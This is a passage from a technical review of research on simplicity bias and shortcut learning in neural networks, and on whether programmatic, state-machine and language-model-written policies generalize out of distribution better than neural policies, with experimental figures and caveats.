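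When the simple feature was missing from the data, the networks reached 100% accuracy, so they could learn the banded features. They didn't use them when the simple feature was present, even with as many as 249 banded features in the data. In another dataset, the simplest feature had five bands and the others had seven, and the networks used only the five-band feature. So which feature a network uses depends on the features' relative simplicity.

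The pattern also held for images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on that task alone.

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one linear feature, one three-band feature and many noise features. After training, the weights on the linear feature are roughly √d times as large as those on the three-band feature, where d is the number of inputs. This holds even if the gap between the classes is much narrower along the linear feature, so that a small disturbance can flip the network's answer.

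These experiments show that the effect of simplicity bias depends on which features shift, although they are often cited as evidence that the bias hurts. Scrambling the simple feature ruined the networks' performance, while scrambling all the complex ones did no damage. The data were artificial, so neither kind of feature was the intended one. The bias is harmful in practice if spurious cues tend to be simpler than the features people care about, as Shah and colleagues hypothesize.

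The bias can also lower accuracy without any shift. In another dataset, the simple feature predicted the label only 95% of the time, while every seven-band feature predicted it perfectly. The networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 94–95% on new data. Their training accuracy was at least 98%, so they must have memorized many of the exceptions.

### Training models to disagree

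Training several networks from different starting weights doesn't solve the problem, because they all learn the same simple feature. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, therefore trained a collection of models together and penalized them for being alike. The penalty uses input gradients, which measure how much a model's top score would change if each input feature changed slightly. If one model relies on the bird and another on the background, their gradients are large in different places. The full training objective is to minimize

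Σᵢ Rᵢ + λ Σ_{i≠j} Σₖ ∇gᵢ(hₖ) · ∇gⱼ(hₖ).

Rᵢ is the ordinary training loss of model i, hₖ is training example k as the models receive it, usually after a shared network has processed it, and gᵢ(hₖ) is model i's top score on that example. The dot product is large when two models respond to the same features in the same way. The first term keeps the models accurate on the training examples, and the second makes their predictions diverge as inputs move away from those examples. Since ordinary training finds the simplest solution, models that differ from it have to be more complex.

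The researchers tested this on collages of four small images, each of which predicted the label in training. For each test, they randomized three of the four images and reported the best of 32 models. The upper bounds in the table come from training the same kind of network with only one informative image.

| Informative image | Upper bound | 32 ordinary models | 32 models with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
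| Handwritten digit | 99.7% | 99.7% | 95.6% |
| House number | 89.7% | 50.0% | 81.8% |
| Item of clothing | 77.4% | 51.2% | 69.2% |
| Photographed object | 68.7% | 50.1% | 61.1% |

With two classes, 50% is chance, so every ordinary model relied on the handwritten digit. With the penalty, some models learned to use each of the other three images.

Someone still has to choose among the models, and Teney and colleagues argue that the choice cannot be made from the training data alone. If a bird's shape and a blue sky predict the label equally well, the same photographs and labels could be used to train a sky detector. A validation set from the same distribution doesn't help, because the sky detector also scores well on it. The missing information could come from a few examples of shifted data, pairs of examples that differ only in the feature that matters, or an expert who inspects what each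 model uses. Teney and colleagues found that plotting the input gradients showed which part of a collage a model relied on. Interpretability is then useful for selecting a model, without constraining the model to be interpretable.

Their argument applies to interpretability constraints too. A constraint that contains no information about the task can favour the intended rule only by luck.

The gains were smaller on more realistic images. In one test, models learned to recognize activities such as climbing from photographs of them in their typical settings, and the test photographs showed the same activities elsewhere. The best of 64 models scored 67.1% with the penalty and 64.9% without it. But a standard penalty on the size of the gradients, which favours smoother functions, reached 67.0%, so this is weak evidence that the gain came from greater complexity. On PACS, from DomainBed, the penalty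 raised the best model's score from 82.9% to 84.2%. All of these figures come from picking the best model on the test set, so they show what a perfect choice could achieve. For a randomly chosen PACS model, the penalty raised the score from 82.0% to 82.9%.

### What longer training does

If networks learn the simple feature first, one might hope that they learn the others later. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, give reasons to expect the opposite. They analyse networks with one hidden layer and very small starting weights. Early in training, each hidden unit moves almost independently, and its direction v is governed by

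G(v) = (1/2n) Σᵢ yᵢ · max(v·xᵢ, 0),

where xᵢ is a training input, yᵢ is its label (+1 or −1) and n is the number of examples. G measures how well the output of a single unit pointing in direction v tracks the labels. The units that come to matter all turn towards the few directions in which G is most extreme, and adding more units doesn't add more such directions. In the middle stage, these units grow without turning much.

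The analysis of the last stage covers data in which the two classes occupy opposite pairs of corners, so no single linear boundary separates them. On this data, the network converges to a solution that uses only the directions it found at the start, while the other directions' share of the weights becomes negligible. The proof of this result assumes that a four-unit version of the network converges in a particular way, which the researchers supported with simulations.

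They then tried a deeper network on digits paired with photographs from ten classes. In training, each digit always appeared with the same class of photograph, and in testing the pairing was random. At intervals they froze the network and trained a simple classifier to identify the photograph's class from the network's internal features. Its accuracy peaked at about 45%, compared with around 90% for a network trained on the photographs alone, then fell by about eight points between epochs 64 and 256 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The drop appeared only when the classifier had a mild penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, accuracy held steady but the classifier needed much larger weights. Late training therefore seems to have weakened the information about the photograph without erasing it.

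The pairing in that experiment had no exceptions, so no training example penalized the network for relying on the digit. Exceptions may change the effect of longer training. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) proposes that once a network has fully learned a shortcut, the examples that fit it produce almost no training signal, which gives the few exceptions enough influence to teach the intended feature. But a network can memorize the exceptions instead, as happened with ordinary training on Waterbirds.

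### Making the shortcut stronger or weaker

A cue's simplicity is only one influence on whether a network uses it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for a simplified network under which training picks up the spurious cue faster than the intended feature at the start:

βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ.

Here βˢ and βᶜ are the strengths of the spurious and intended features in the input, and α reflects how often the spurious feature agrees with the label. A spurious feature that agrees 95% of the time, as the background does in Waterbirds, needs to be only about 1.11 times as strong as the intended feature to be learned faster.

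Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, varied both the strength of a cue and the bias of the learner. They compared two optimizers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights during training. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a network tends to learn features one at a time, strongest first. Muon, which is newer and faster, rescales its updates so that the network learns all features at about the same rate, which removes this form of simplicity bias.

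One experiment trained networks with SGD or Muon on handwritten digits with one added pixel, whose position indicated the label, and tested them on digits without the pixel. When the pixel was dim, the SGD network reached the higher peak accuracy, because the shape of the digit was the stronger feature and SGD learned it first. As the pixel became brighter, the Muon network came out ahead. So SGD's bias toward the stronger feature helped or hurt depending on whether that feature was the shape or the pixel.

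"Check which pixel is lit" is a far shorter rule than any description of a handwritten 7, and a person would call it simpler however dim the pixel is. But when the pixel was dim, the SGD network learned the digit first. A rule that is simple to state in a readable language is therefore not always simple for a network to learn, and a constraint that favours short readable rules could push a model towards a shortcut that ordinary training would have been slow to learn.

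In two further experiments, Dragutinović and colleagues made the intended rule the simplest one. In the first, a network received the numbers 1 to 4 in seven encodings and had to produce the same four answers through seven output channels. It saw only 14 of the 49 combinations in training. With SGD, it also got the other 35 right, because it learned one shared mapping. With a simplified form of Muon, it fitted the training combinations perfectly but failed on the rest. In the second experiment, a small transformer learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. On steps of −2, which were not in training, the SGD version did nearly as well as on steps of 2, while the Muon version did poorly. Making Muon learn the weights in sequence helped, which supports the explanation that the order of learning caused the difference.

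### Changing the bias in larger models and other tasks

The activation function, which each unit applies to its input, also affects how simple a network's functions are. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for the best activation function for each of more than 20 datasets. They repeatedly adjusted the function's shape and trained a new network with it. They measured complexity by how much a network's output rises and falls along straight lines between training examples.

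For image classification, the search found no activation function much better than the standard ReLU, which favours simple functions. For tabular data, predicting numerical values and modular arithmetic, it found activation functions that worked better and made the networks more complex. On modular addition, for example, the networks learned about ten times faster. Most of these tests used new data from the training distribution, so they don't show how the preference for simple functions affects generalization under shift.

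The results on tabular data show that this kind of simplicity has little to do with readability. A small decision tree is easy to read, but its output jumps at every threshold, so it can be complex by this measure. Decision trees often beat ordinary networks on such data, and the new activation functions closed the gap by giving networks the same sharp jumps at thresholds of single variables.

One experiment that did involve a shift used images combining a digit with a photograph, both of which predicted the label in training. The ReLU network relied on the digit and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. An activation function chosen to favour the photograph made the network rely on it more, but with enough training the network went back to relying mostly on the digit. The search for that function also used validation images in which only the photograph was informative,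 the kind of extra information that is necessary according to the 2021 work.

In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) studied CLIP models, which are much larger. They measured each model's simplicity bias by dividing its sensitivity to low-frequency patterns (broad, gradual changes across the image) by its sensitivity to high-frequency ones (fine detail). To strengthen the bias in two of the models, they made the activation functions smoother.

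For the smaller model, fine-tuned on the CIFAR-10 images, a stronger bias raised accuracy from 96.0% to 96.7% on the original test set. On two newly collected test sets, it rose from 90.2% to 92.3% and from 86.0% to 87.2%. Results were less consistent on wildlife photographs from new camera locations. With a slightly smoother activation function, the larger model's score rose from 27.5 to 30.9, but the smaller model's fell from 27.4 to 27.0, even though it gained almost four points in distribution. A third model, with a different architecture, improved by nearly two points whether the researchers strengthened or weakened the bias. Differences of this size may be partly noise, and the researchers identified the best settings from the test results.

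The same change made the models easier to attack. When Chang and colleagues altered the pixels slightly with a standard method for causing errors, the smaller model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 41.2% with the original activation function and 26.6% with the smoother one that had done well on the new test sets. So a network can become more robust to one kind of shift and less robust to another. A frequency measure also doesn't show whether a broad pattern is the intended one, since a bird's outline and the water behind it are both fairly broad patterns.

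Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, penalized complexity directly. They blended pairs of training images in varying proportions, fitted a polynomial to how the network's outputs changed with the blend, and penalized the higher-degree terms. When they fine-tuned a CLIP model on ImageNet photographs, the penalty raised average accuracy on five shifted test sets from 53.7% to 55.3%. Accuracy in distribution also rose, from 81.4% to 82.2%, which would account for some of the gain. The penalty also helped game-playing agents on unseen levels in all four games tested, but these levels come from the same generator as the training levels, and nothing suggests that a shortcut learned in training would fail on them. The researchers report that the method may fail when the simpler features are easier to exploit but less desirable,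 as they are by design in shortcut datasets.

### A constraint that is true of the problem

Some constraints make a function simpler by building in a fact about the task. *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (Glowacki, 2026) tests one in particle physics. Collisions at accelerators produce jets, which are narrow sprays of particles, and Glowacki trained a transformer to tell jets started by gluons from jets started by W bosons. According to relativity, the underlying physics is the same for observers moving at different constant velocities, a property called Lorentz symmetry. For the constrained version of the model, Glowacki therefore added a training penalty that applied whenever re-expressing the jet's particles from a moving observer's viewpoint changed the output.

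The constrained model was simpler by two measures. Its training loss curved far less sharply around the solution, and a smaller network could learn to imitate it more closely. In distribution it did slightly worse, with an AUC of 0.985 compared with 0.988 for the unconstrained model. Glowacki then replaced the W bosons with particles that neither model had seen in training. The constraint raised AUC from 0.936 to 0.943 on Z bosons, which produce similar jets, and from 0.418 to 0.532 on top quarks, whose jets have a different structure.

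Both gains are uncertain because each figure averages only three training runs, and for Z bosons the uncertainty ranges overlap. For top quarks, the unconstrained model did worse than guessing and the constrained model did only slightly better than guessing, so neither would be useful for finding them.

The experiment also has no control that separates the effect of simplicity from the effect of physics. The penalty made the function simpler, but it also encoded a real symmetry of jets that the training labels didn't provide. Comparing it with a penalty that smoothed the function equally without encoding the symmetry would show which mattered. If Teney and colleagues are right that good performance under shift requires extra information, the symmetry is the more likely explanation.

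A constraint of this kind helps only to the extent that the symmetry is real. Requiring the same answer for a picture and its upside-down copy is sensible for satellite photographs, but a model that does so can't tell a 6 from a 9. Even a true symmetry may hold only approximately in the data. Particle detectors miss some particles and mismeasure others, so recorded jets don't obey Lorentz symmetry exactly. Glowacki used a penalty because a model that had to obey the symmetry exactly could be too restricted to fit real measurements.

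## Do policies written as programs generalize better than neural policies?

Glowacki's penalty built one physical law into a neural network. A programming language for controllers can build in much more, such as the rule that a car should steer harder the further it is from the middle of the road. Between 2018 and 2021, four papers reported that policies (rules for choosing actions) written in such languages kept working in new environments where policies computed by neural networks failed. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) re-examined these claims in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* and found that neural policies could often do as well after simple changes to their training.

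These experiments mostly use reinforcement learning, in which a policy acts in a simulator, receives a numerical reward after each action, and is adjusted to increase that reward. They test out-of-distribution generalization by running the trained policy in a new environment, such as a different race track or a larger grid, usually without further training.

### How a search finds a driving program

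Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, used the car-racing simulator TORCS. At each moment the policy reads 29 sensors, including the engine speed and the car's position relative to the centre of the track, and sets the acceleration and steering. There are far too many possible programs to search them all, so the researchers limited the search with a grammar, called a sketch, that allows only programs made of simple controllers and if-then-else rules for switching between them.

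Each controller is a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, a standard engineering device for keeping a reading near a target. If hₜ is the current reading and ε the target, the controller's output is

c₁(ε − hₜ) + c₂ Σ(ε − h) + c₃(hₜ₋₁ − hₜ),

where the sum covers the last five readings. The constant c₁ sets the response to the current error, c₂ the response to an error that persists, and c₃ the response to a change in the reading.

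One program for acceleration uses only two of the 29 sensors. It sets the target engine speed to 0.44 when the car is within 0.001 of the centre of the track and to 0.40 otherwise, in the simulator's units. The controllers for these two cases both use c₁ = 3.97, c₂ = 0.01 and c₃ = 48.79.

Searching directly for the program with the highest reward works badly, because a small edit can change the reward erratically. The researchers' method, neurally directed program search (NDPS), therefore uses a neural network as a teacher:

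1. Train a network with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a standard reinforcement learning method, and record its sensor readings and actions over a lap.
2. List program shapes that the sketch allows, with blanks for the constants. Fill in the constants that make each program's actions most like the teacher's, and start from the program that earns the most reward in the simulator.
3. Drive a lap with the current program, and record what the teacher would have done in each situation that comes up.
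4. Try programs of similar shape, giving priority to shorter ones, and fit their constants again. Keep the program e with the smallest total distance Σ‖e(h) − e_N(h)‖ from the teacher e_N, summed over all recorded situations h.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the reward stops improving.

Step 3 is necessary because a program makes mistakes that the teacher never makes, such as heading for a wall, and the teacher's laps contain no example of how to recover. When Verma and colleagues left out this step, twelve hours of searching found no program that could complete a lap. The search also failed without the sketch. Removing the if-then-else rules made almost no difference on the easier of the two training tracks, where the lap time was 61.60 seconds without them and 61.56 with. A single PID controller for each action was enough there, and people supplied the idea of using one.

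### What the four papers reported

Verma and colleagues trained programs and DDPG networks on two tracks, then tested the policies from each track on two unseen tracks of comparable difficulty. The networks drove faster on the training tracks, with lap times of 0:54 and 1:50 compared with 1:02 and 2:39 for the programs. But the programs finished on all four unseen tracks, while the networks crashed on all four.

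The programs also steered more smoothly and coped better with faulty sensors. When the engine-speed and track-position sensors failed half the time, the program trained on the easier track drove 1,976 metres before crashing, while the network drove 21. The researchers chose those two sensors because the programs depend on them, so the programs' advantage did not come from ignoring the faulty inputs.

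NDPS copies a fixed network, which works poorly if the network does things that no short program can imitate. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019) addressed this in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* with PROPEL, which alternates between neural and programmatic policies. PROPEL starts from a program π and trains a network f to correct the program's output. The combined policy is π(s) + λf(s), where s is the current situation and λ limits the size of the corrections. PROPEL then searches for a new program that imitates the combined policy, and repeats. The starting program was a very slow handwritten controller that never crashed.

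The researchers trained policies on each of five tracks and tested them on the other four, with 25 runs for each training track. PROPEL's programs could usually complete a lap in 10 of the 20 pairings of training and test track, and DDPG's networks in two. This comparison exaggerates the difference in generalization, because on two of the tracks most DDPG runs hadn't learned to complete a lap of the track they were trained on. In the 12 pairings where policies were trained on one of the other three tracks, the programs succeeded in five and the networks in two. PROPEL also started from a safe handwritten controller, which DDPG didn't have.

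In *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced LEAPS, a method that learns programs without a teacher. They tested it on KAREL, a set of tasks in which an agent moves around a walled grid and picks up or puts down markers. The programs combine loops and if-then rules with five actions and a few yes-or-no perceptions, such as whether the cell in front is clear. LEAPS first trains a network to convert 35,000 random programs into lists of numbers and back, so that programs with similar behaviour get similar numbers. For each task, it samples lists, decodes them into programs, runs the programs, and samples again near the lists whose programs earned the most reward.

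LEAPS searched for programs on grids of 8 by 8 or 12 by 12 cells, and the researchers then ran those programs on 100 by 100 grids. On the stair-climbing and maze tasks, the programs scored a perfect 1.00 at both sizes, while no neural policy scored above 0.04 on the large grids. One neural baseline took the whole grid as input and could not accept a larger one, so the researchers retrained it from scratch at the new size, and its score therefore doesn't measure generalization. They also tried a fully convolutional network, which accepts grids of any size, and it failed without retraining.

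The programs for other tasks generalized less well. In TopOff, the agent has to add a marker wherever it finds one along the bottom row. The training grids had three such markers on average, and LEAPS found a program that repeats its routine three times. The program's score fell from 0.81 on small grids to 0.21 on large ones. For Harvester, where the agent has to clear all markers from the grid, LEAPS found a fixed list of moves with no loops, and its score fell from 0.45 to zero. Both programs are easy to read, but they work only on grids about as large as those in training.

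Programs corrected by people can still depend on the size of the training grid. Three people with programming experience edited some of the weaker programs, raising the average score by 97% with three edits and 125% with five. For FourCorner, where the agent has to visit each corner of the grid, one edited program scored 1.00 by moving exactly nine cells along each side. That distance is right for the training grid but falls far short of the next corner on a 100 by 100 grid.

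Trivedi and colleagues tested another shift by training policies on a fraction of the possible marker layouts and testing them on all the layouts. When trained on 5% of the layouts, the program for TopOff scored 0.67 and the whole-grid network 0.13. But on Harvester the program scored 0.01, the network 0.04, and a decision tree 0.44, so the best kind of policy depended on the task.

*Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize* (Inala, Bastani and colleagues, 2020) represents policies as state machines, which switch between a few modes of action. In its PARKING task, a car has to leave a space between two parked cars. One mode drives forward and to the left until the car in front is close, and another drives backward and to the right until the car behind is close. The policy alternates between these modes until the way is clear, then straightens the car. In a tighter space,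 it follows the same rules but alternates more times.

A teacher and a student learn these policies together. The teacher uses a model of the car's physics to compute a separate sequence of actions for each starting position. The student fits one state machine to all the sequences, and the teacher then revises the sequences to make them easier for the student to imitate. Optimizing the state machines directly performed poorly even in training.

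Inala and colleagues compared state machines with neural policies on six control tasks in which the test conditions differed from training. In PARKING, for example, the gap between the parked cars was wider in training than in testing. The state machines solved every test case in four tasks, including PARKING, and most cases in the other two. The neural policies mostly did well in training but did poorly on the test cases in all but two tasks. For each method, the researchers reported whichever of five runs had done best in training.

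### TORCS with a more cautious reward

Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs finished the unseen tracks because they drove slowly. They therefore trained neural policies with a reward that favours caution. At each moment, the policy earns

βVₓ cos θ − |Vₓ sin θ| − Vₓ|d|,

where Vₓ is the car's forward speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the distance from the centre of the track. The original reward has β = 1, and the cautious one has β = 0.5.

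Every term contains the speed, so for a car moving forward the reward equals Vₓ(β cos θ − |sin θ| − |d|). Going faster increases the reward only while the expression in brackets is positive. For a car in the centre of the track, this means θ must be below 45° when β = 1, and below about 27° when β = 0.5. The cautious reward therefore starts penalizing speed at a smaller angle, which the car may reach in a sharp bend.

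Lap times are in minutes and seconds. The last column shows how many of the cautious networks that learned the training track also finished the unseen track.

| Track | NDPS program | Network, β = 1 | Network, β = 0.5 | Cautious networks that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:02 | 0:54 | 1:17 | |
| G-Track-2 | 1:41 | crashed | 1:48 | 10 of 13 (76%) |
| E-Road | 1:52 | crashed | 1:54 | 9 of 13 (69%) |
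| Aalborg (training) | 2:39 | 1:50 | 2:24 | |
| Alpine-2 | 3:17 | crashed | 3:13 | 4 of 4 |
| Ruudskogen | 3:20 | crashed | 2:46 | 4 of 4 |

Most of the successful networks could therefore drive on new tracks. The networks trained on Aalborg did so even though they were faster than the program on all three tracks, so a network doesn't have to be slower than a program to generalize.

However, only 13 of 30 training runs on G-Track-1 and 4 of 15 on Aalborg produced a network that could complete a lap. About a third of all 30 G-Track-1 networks finished each unseen track. A developer could discard the 17 failed networks without testing them on new tracks, but three or four of the remaining 13 would still have crashed on each new track.

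The experiment also doesn't measure how much the change in reward contributed. Rajabpour and colleagues took the results for β = 1 from the 2018 paper instead of retraining those networks with their own settings. Other differences in training could explain part of the improvement.

### KAREL with the program's inputs

For KAREL, Rajabpour and colleagues gave the neural policy the same perceptions as the programs, plus the agent's last action. The last action matters because the agent's immediate surroundings can look the same in different situations, such as going up or down a staircase. A program can tell these apart by its position in a loop, but a network without memory needs other information.

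The table shows average scores on small grids, followed by scores on 100 by 100 grids. The first three columns come from Trivedi and colleagues. The whole-grid network is the fully convolutional one, and the recurrent network is an LSTM, which carries an internal state from step to step.

| Task | LEAPS program | Whole-grid network | Recurrent network, program's inputs | Small network, program's inputs and last action |
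|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → −0.20 | 0.13 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.97 → 0.01 | 1.00 → 0.04 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.28 → 0.01 | 0.63 → 0.15 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.20 → 0.00 | 0.36 → 0.37 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45 → 0.00 | 0.46 → 0.02 | 0.32 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.04 |

The small network did at least as well as the program on all five tasks and scored 1.00 on the large grids in four of them. These scores are averages over 30 training runs.

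The narrow input removes most of the shift. The perceptions are four independent yes-or-no facts, and there are five possible last actions, so the network can receive only about 80 different inputs. An agent that senses only its immediate surroundings gets much the same inputs on a large grid as on a small one, while the network that sees the whole grid gets an input unlike anything in its training.

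Restricting the inputs also makes the small network a poor example of an opaque model, because someone could list its responses to all 80 inputs in a table of a page or two and check each one. A short program might be easier to follow, but the network is nearly as easy to inspect.

Even with narrow inputs, the recurrent network did not generalize reliably. Rajabpour and colleagues point out that such networks are harder to train, which is consistent with its poor scores on some of the small grids. But the network failed on the large mazes even though it solved the small ones perfectly. One possible reason is that a large maze takes many more steps, so the network's internal state may drift to values that never occurred in training.

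Tuning may explain some of the gap between the two networks. Rajabpour and colleagues tried 216 combinations of settings for their network and chose among them by training reward. For three of the tasks, they also trained on every combination of starting position and goal. Careful tuning can matter more than the method under test, as DomainBed showed for image classifiers.

### PARKING, where both kinds of policy were unreliable

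In PARKING, Rajabpour and colleagues reran the state-machine method and compared it with deep Q-networks (DQN), which learn to estimate the future reward from each possible action. The gap between the parked cars ranged from 12 to 13.5 units in training and from 11 to 12 in testing. They tested each policy on 100 starting positions from each range.

| | Success rate in training | Success rate in testing | Runs that solved all 100 training starts | Runs that solved all 100 test starts |
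|---|---|---|---|---|
| State machines (30 runs) | 0.26 | 0.16 | 2 | 2 |
| DQN (15 runs) | 0.86 | 0.18 | 6 | 0 |

The state machines lost 10 percentage points under the shift, compared with 68 for DQN, but they started from a much lower score. DQN still solved slightly more of the test cases, so the state machines had no advantage in relative robustness, which compares scores after the shift directly.

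The state machines did better in the last two columns. Two state machines and six DQN policies solved every training case, and of these eight, only the two state machines also solved every test case. If the kind of policy made no difference, the chance that both successes would be state machines is 1 in 28. This is some evidence that a state machine that has fully learned the task is more likely to generalize than a DQN policy that has, although it rests on eight policies.

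These results are much worse than the perfect test score that Inala and colleagues reported for PARKING. They reported the best of five runs, but that explains only part of the difference. If 2 in 30 runs produce a perfect policy, five runs will include at least one about 29% of the time. So the original result was somewhat lucky, or the two set-ups differed in a way that affected training.

The two methods differed in training as well as in the kind of policy they produced. The state machines learned from a teacher that used a model of the car's physics, while DQN learned by trial and error from a reward that Rajabpour and colleagues designed for the purpose. A network that learned from the same teacher would be a better comparison.

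### Program, inputs or optimization?

The programs' advantage in the original papers could come from their form as programs, from narrower inputs, or from weaker optimization of the training reward. The experiments only partly separate these explanations.

KAREL gives the strongest evidence for narrower inputs and comes closest to testing the program form. On StairClimber and Maze, the program and the small network had nearly the same inputs, and both scored 1.00 in training and on the large grids. The program form made no difference there, although neither policy could have scored higher. The network did better on TopOff and FourCorner, but only because LEAPS had failed to find correct programs, which Trivedi and colleagues wrote by hand for both tasks in the same language.

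In TORCS, most of the cautious networks finished the new tracks even though they had access to all 29 sensors. So generalizing between tracks didn't require narrow inputs, and the neural form didn't prevent it. But this result doesn't rule out a benefit from the program form, because Rajabpour and colleagues did not train programs with the cautious reward.

Rajabpour and colleagues attribute the original gap in generalization to optimization. Neural networks optimize the training reward better, so they learn to drive at speeds that suit only the training track. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that NDPS and PROPEL programs would also fail on new tracks if a search could find programs that earned more reward in training, but they did not test this.

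The PROPEL results give the conjecture some support. Dividing the length of each training track by the lap time gives the average speed of the programs trained on it:

| Training track | Average speed of PROPEL's programs | Other tracks they could usually finish |
|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 34 m/s | 1 of 4 |
| E-Road | 27 m/s | 1 of 4 |
| Ruudskogen | 26 m/s | 2 of 4 |
| Aalborg | 18 m/s | 3 of 4 |
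| Alpine-2 | 15 m/s | 3 of 4 |

The slower programs carried over to more tracks, as the conjecture predicts. But the slow tracks may also be the difficult ones, and training on a difficult track may prepare a program better for the others. Comparing the two methods also fits the conjecture. NDPS programs trained on Aalborg took 2:39 per lap there and could finish Alpine-2, while PROPEL's took 2:27 and usually crashed on Alpine-2. However, the two papers differed in other ways, such as PROPEL's policies also controlling the brakes.

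Some evidence goes against the conjecture. Verma and colleagues also used PROPEL to train decision trees, which were about as fast on G-Track as the DDPG networks (78.3 and 78.8 seconds per lap). The trees could usually finish a lap of E-Road, where the networks usually crashed, so equal speed in training did not lead to equal results on a new track. But PROPEL had built the trees from a controller that never crashed, and only 4% of the trees crashed on G-Track, compared with 24% of the networks. The trees' advantage may therefore come from that safe starting point rather than from their form.

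Training reward can conflict with generalization outside racing. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) trained graph neural networks to solve planning problems of varying size and compared their generalization with that of symbolic methods that can find provably correct policies. The paper attributes the networks' remaining failures partly to the limited range of functions they can express and partly to a trade-off between generality and optimality. In some domains, a policy that solves every problem cannot solve each one optimally. Rewarding optimal solutions in those domains works against generality, whether the policy is a program or a network.

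None of these experiments separates the effect of the program form from the effect of the knowledge that people built into the language. The TORCS sketch specified feedback controllers, which engineers have refined for decades, and without it the search failed completely. Verma and colleagues attribute the robustness of their programs to a well-designed sketch. To test the program form alone, researchers would have to compare a program with a network that sets the constants of the same controllers and gets the same reward on the training track.

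A benefit from the program form is most plausible in PARKING, because Rajabpour and colleagues could not find a neural policy that reliably generalized there. They suggest that future benchmarks use tasks that require data structures such as stacks or queues, which networks struggle to learn, and they tried one such task, a maze.

### Programs written by language models

By 2026, researchers were using language models to write the programs. In *Code to Control* (2026), a language model writes the structure of a controller, and for continuous control tasks numerical optimization then fits its constants. NDPS also separates structure from constants, but it gets the structure from a human sketch and a search over program shapes. On the video game Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, *Code to Control*'s method scored +18, while the three other methods based on language models scored between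 −19 and −17.

These Pong scores show that the method finds good programs, but they don't measure generalization to a changed game. The programs also take descriptions of the game's objects as input, so a fair comparison would give a neural policy the same descriptions. Prior knowledge is harder to equalize, because a language model was probably trained on many explanations of how to play Pong and many programs that play it, while an ordinary neural policy starts with random weights.

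*EliteTable* (2026) has a language model repeatedly revise a policy's source code, changing both its structure and its constants. It ran ten searches on each of several standard control tasks, and the programs improved. But it has no matched comparison with neural training. It also used a fixed set of test episodes for each task, so its results don't show that the programs would work on a different distribution of episodes.

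## Are there tasks on which only an explicit program or formula carries over?

In some tasks, the test cases are larger than any in training or lie outside the training range, but one algorithm or law gives the right answer at every size. SparseMaze, the maze that Rajabpour and colleagues tried, is one such task. Explicit programs and formulas should do especially well on these tasks, because a correct one needs no change when the input grows.

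### A maze that calls for a queue

In the KAREL mazes, an agent can reach the goal by following the wall on its right. The corridors in SparseMaze are two cells wide, so the agent often has no wall to follow and needs to remember where it has been.

Rajabpour and colleagues used FunSearch, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and an automatic test scores each version. After 21 rounds, the language model had written breadth-first search. This algorithm explores the open cells one step from the start, then those two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal, so it finds a shortest path on a map of any size.

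The program scored 1.00 on both 20 by 20 and 100 by 100 mazes. A recurrent network trained by reinforcement learning on the small mazes scored 0.09 on those and 0.11 on the large ones. Because the network never learned to solve the small mazes, its score on the large ones doesn't measure generalization. The network's scores are averages over 30 training runs, but the program comes from a single FunSearch run, so it is unclear how often the search would succeed.

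The program also had an easier problem. Rajabpour and colleagues describe an agent that senses only nearby cells, and they acknowledge that breadth-first search assumes the agent can jump between distant cells. Their program avoids this by reading a map of all the walls and the position of the goal, then planning the whole route before the first move. The language model's prompt included instructions for accessing both. As with Pong, the language model had prior knowledge that the network lacked. A fairer test would give a network the same map and train it on correct routes.

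### A formula for dark matter

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a dataset, using operations such as addition, division and powers. It works best with few input variables. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) extended it to larger problems by first training a neural network and then finding formulas for the network's parts.

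The researchers used a graph network, which computes a "message" for each pair of neighbouring objects, adds up the messages each object receives, and predicts a property of the object from the sum. A training penalty pushed most message components towards zero. The researchers then fitted one formula to the remaining component and another to the final prediction, combined the formulas, and refitted the constants to the original data.

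One of their datasets was a simulation of 215,854 dark matter halos, which are clumps of matter held together by gravity. The task was to predict a halo's overdensity δ, the relative excess of matter at its location over the average. The method found

δᵢ ≈ C₁ + eᵢ / (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ), where eᵢ = Σ_{j≠i} (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆|rᵢ − rⱼ|)^C₇).

Mᵢ is the mass of halo i, rᵢ is its position, and C₁ to C₇ are fitted constants. Heavy neighbours raise the prediction, and distant ones count for less.

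To test generalization, Cranmer and colleagues removed the 20% of halos with δ above 1, where matter is more than twice as dense as average. They repeated the whole procedure on the rest and obtained a formula of the same form. The table shows the average absolute errors.

| | Halos used in training | Held-out dense halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula extracted from it | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

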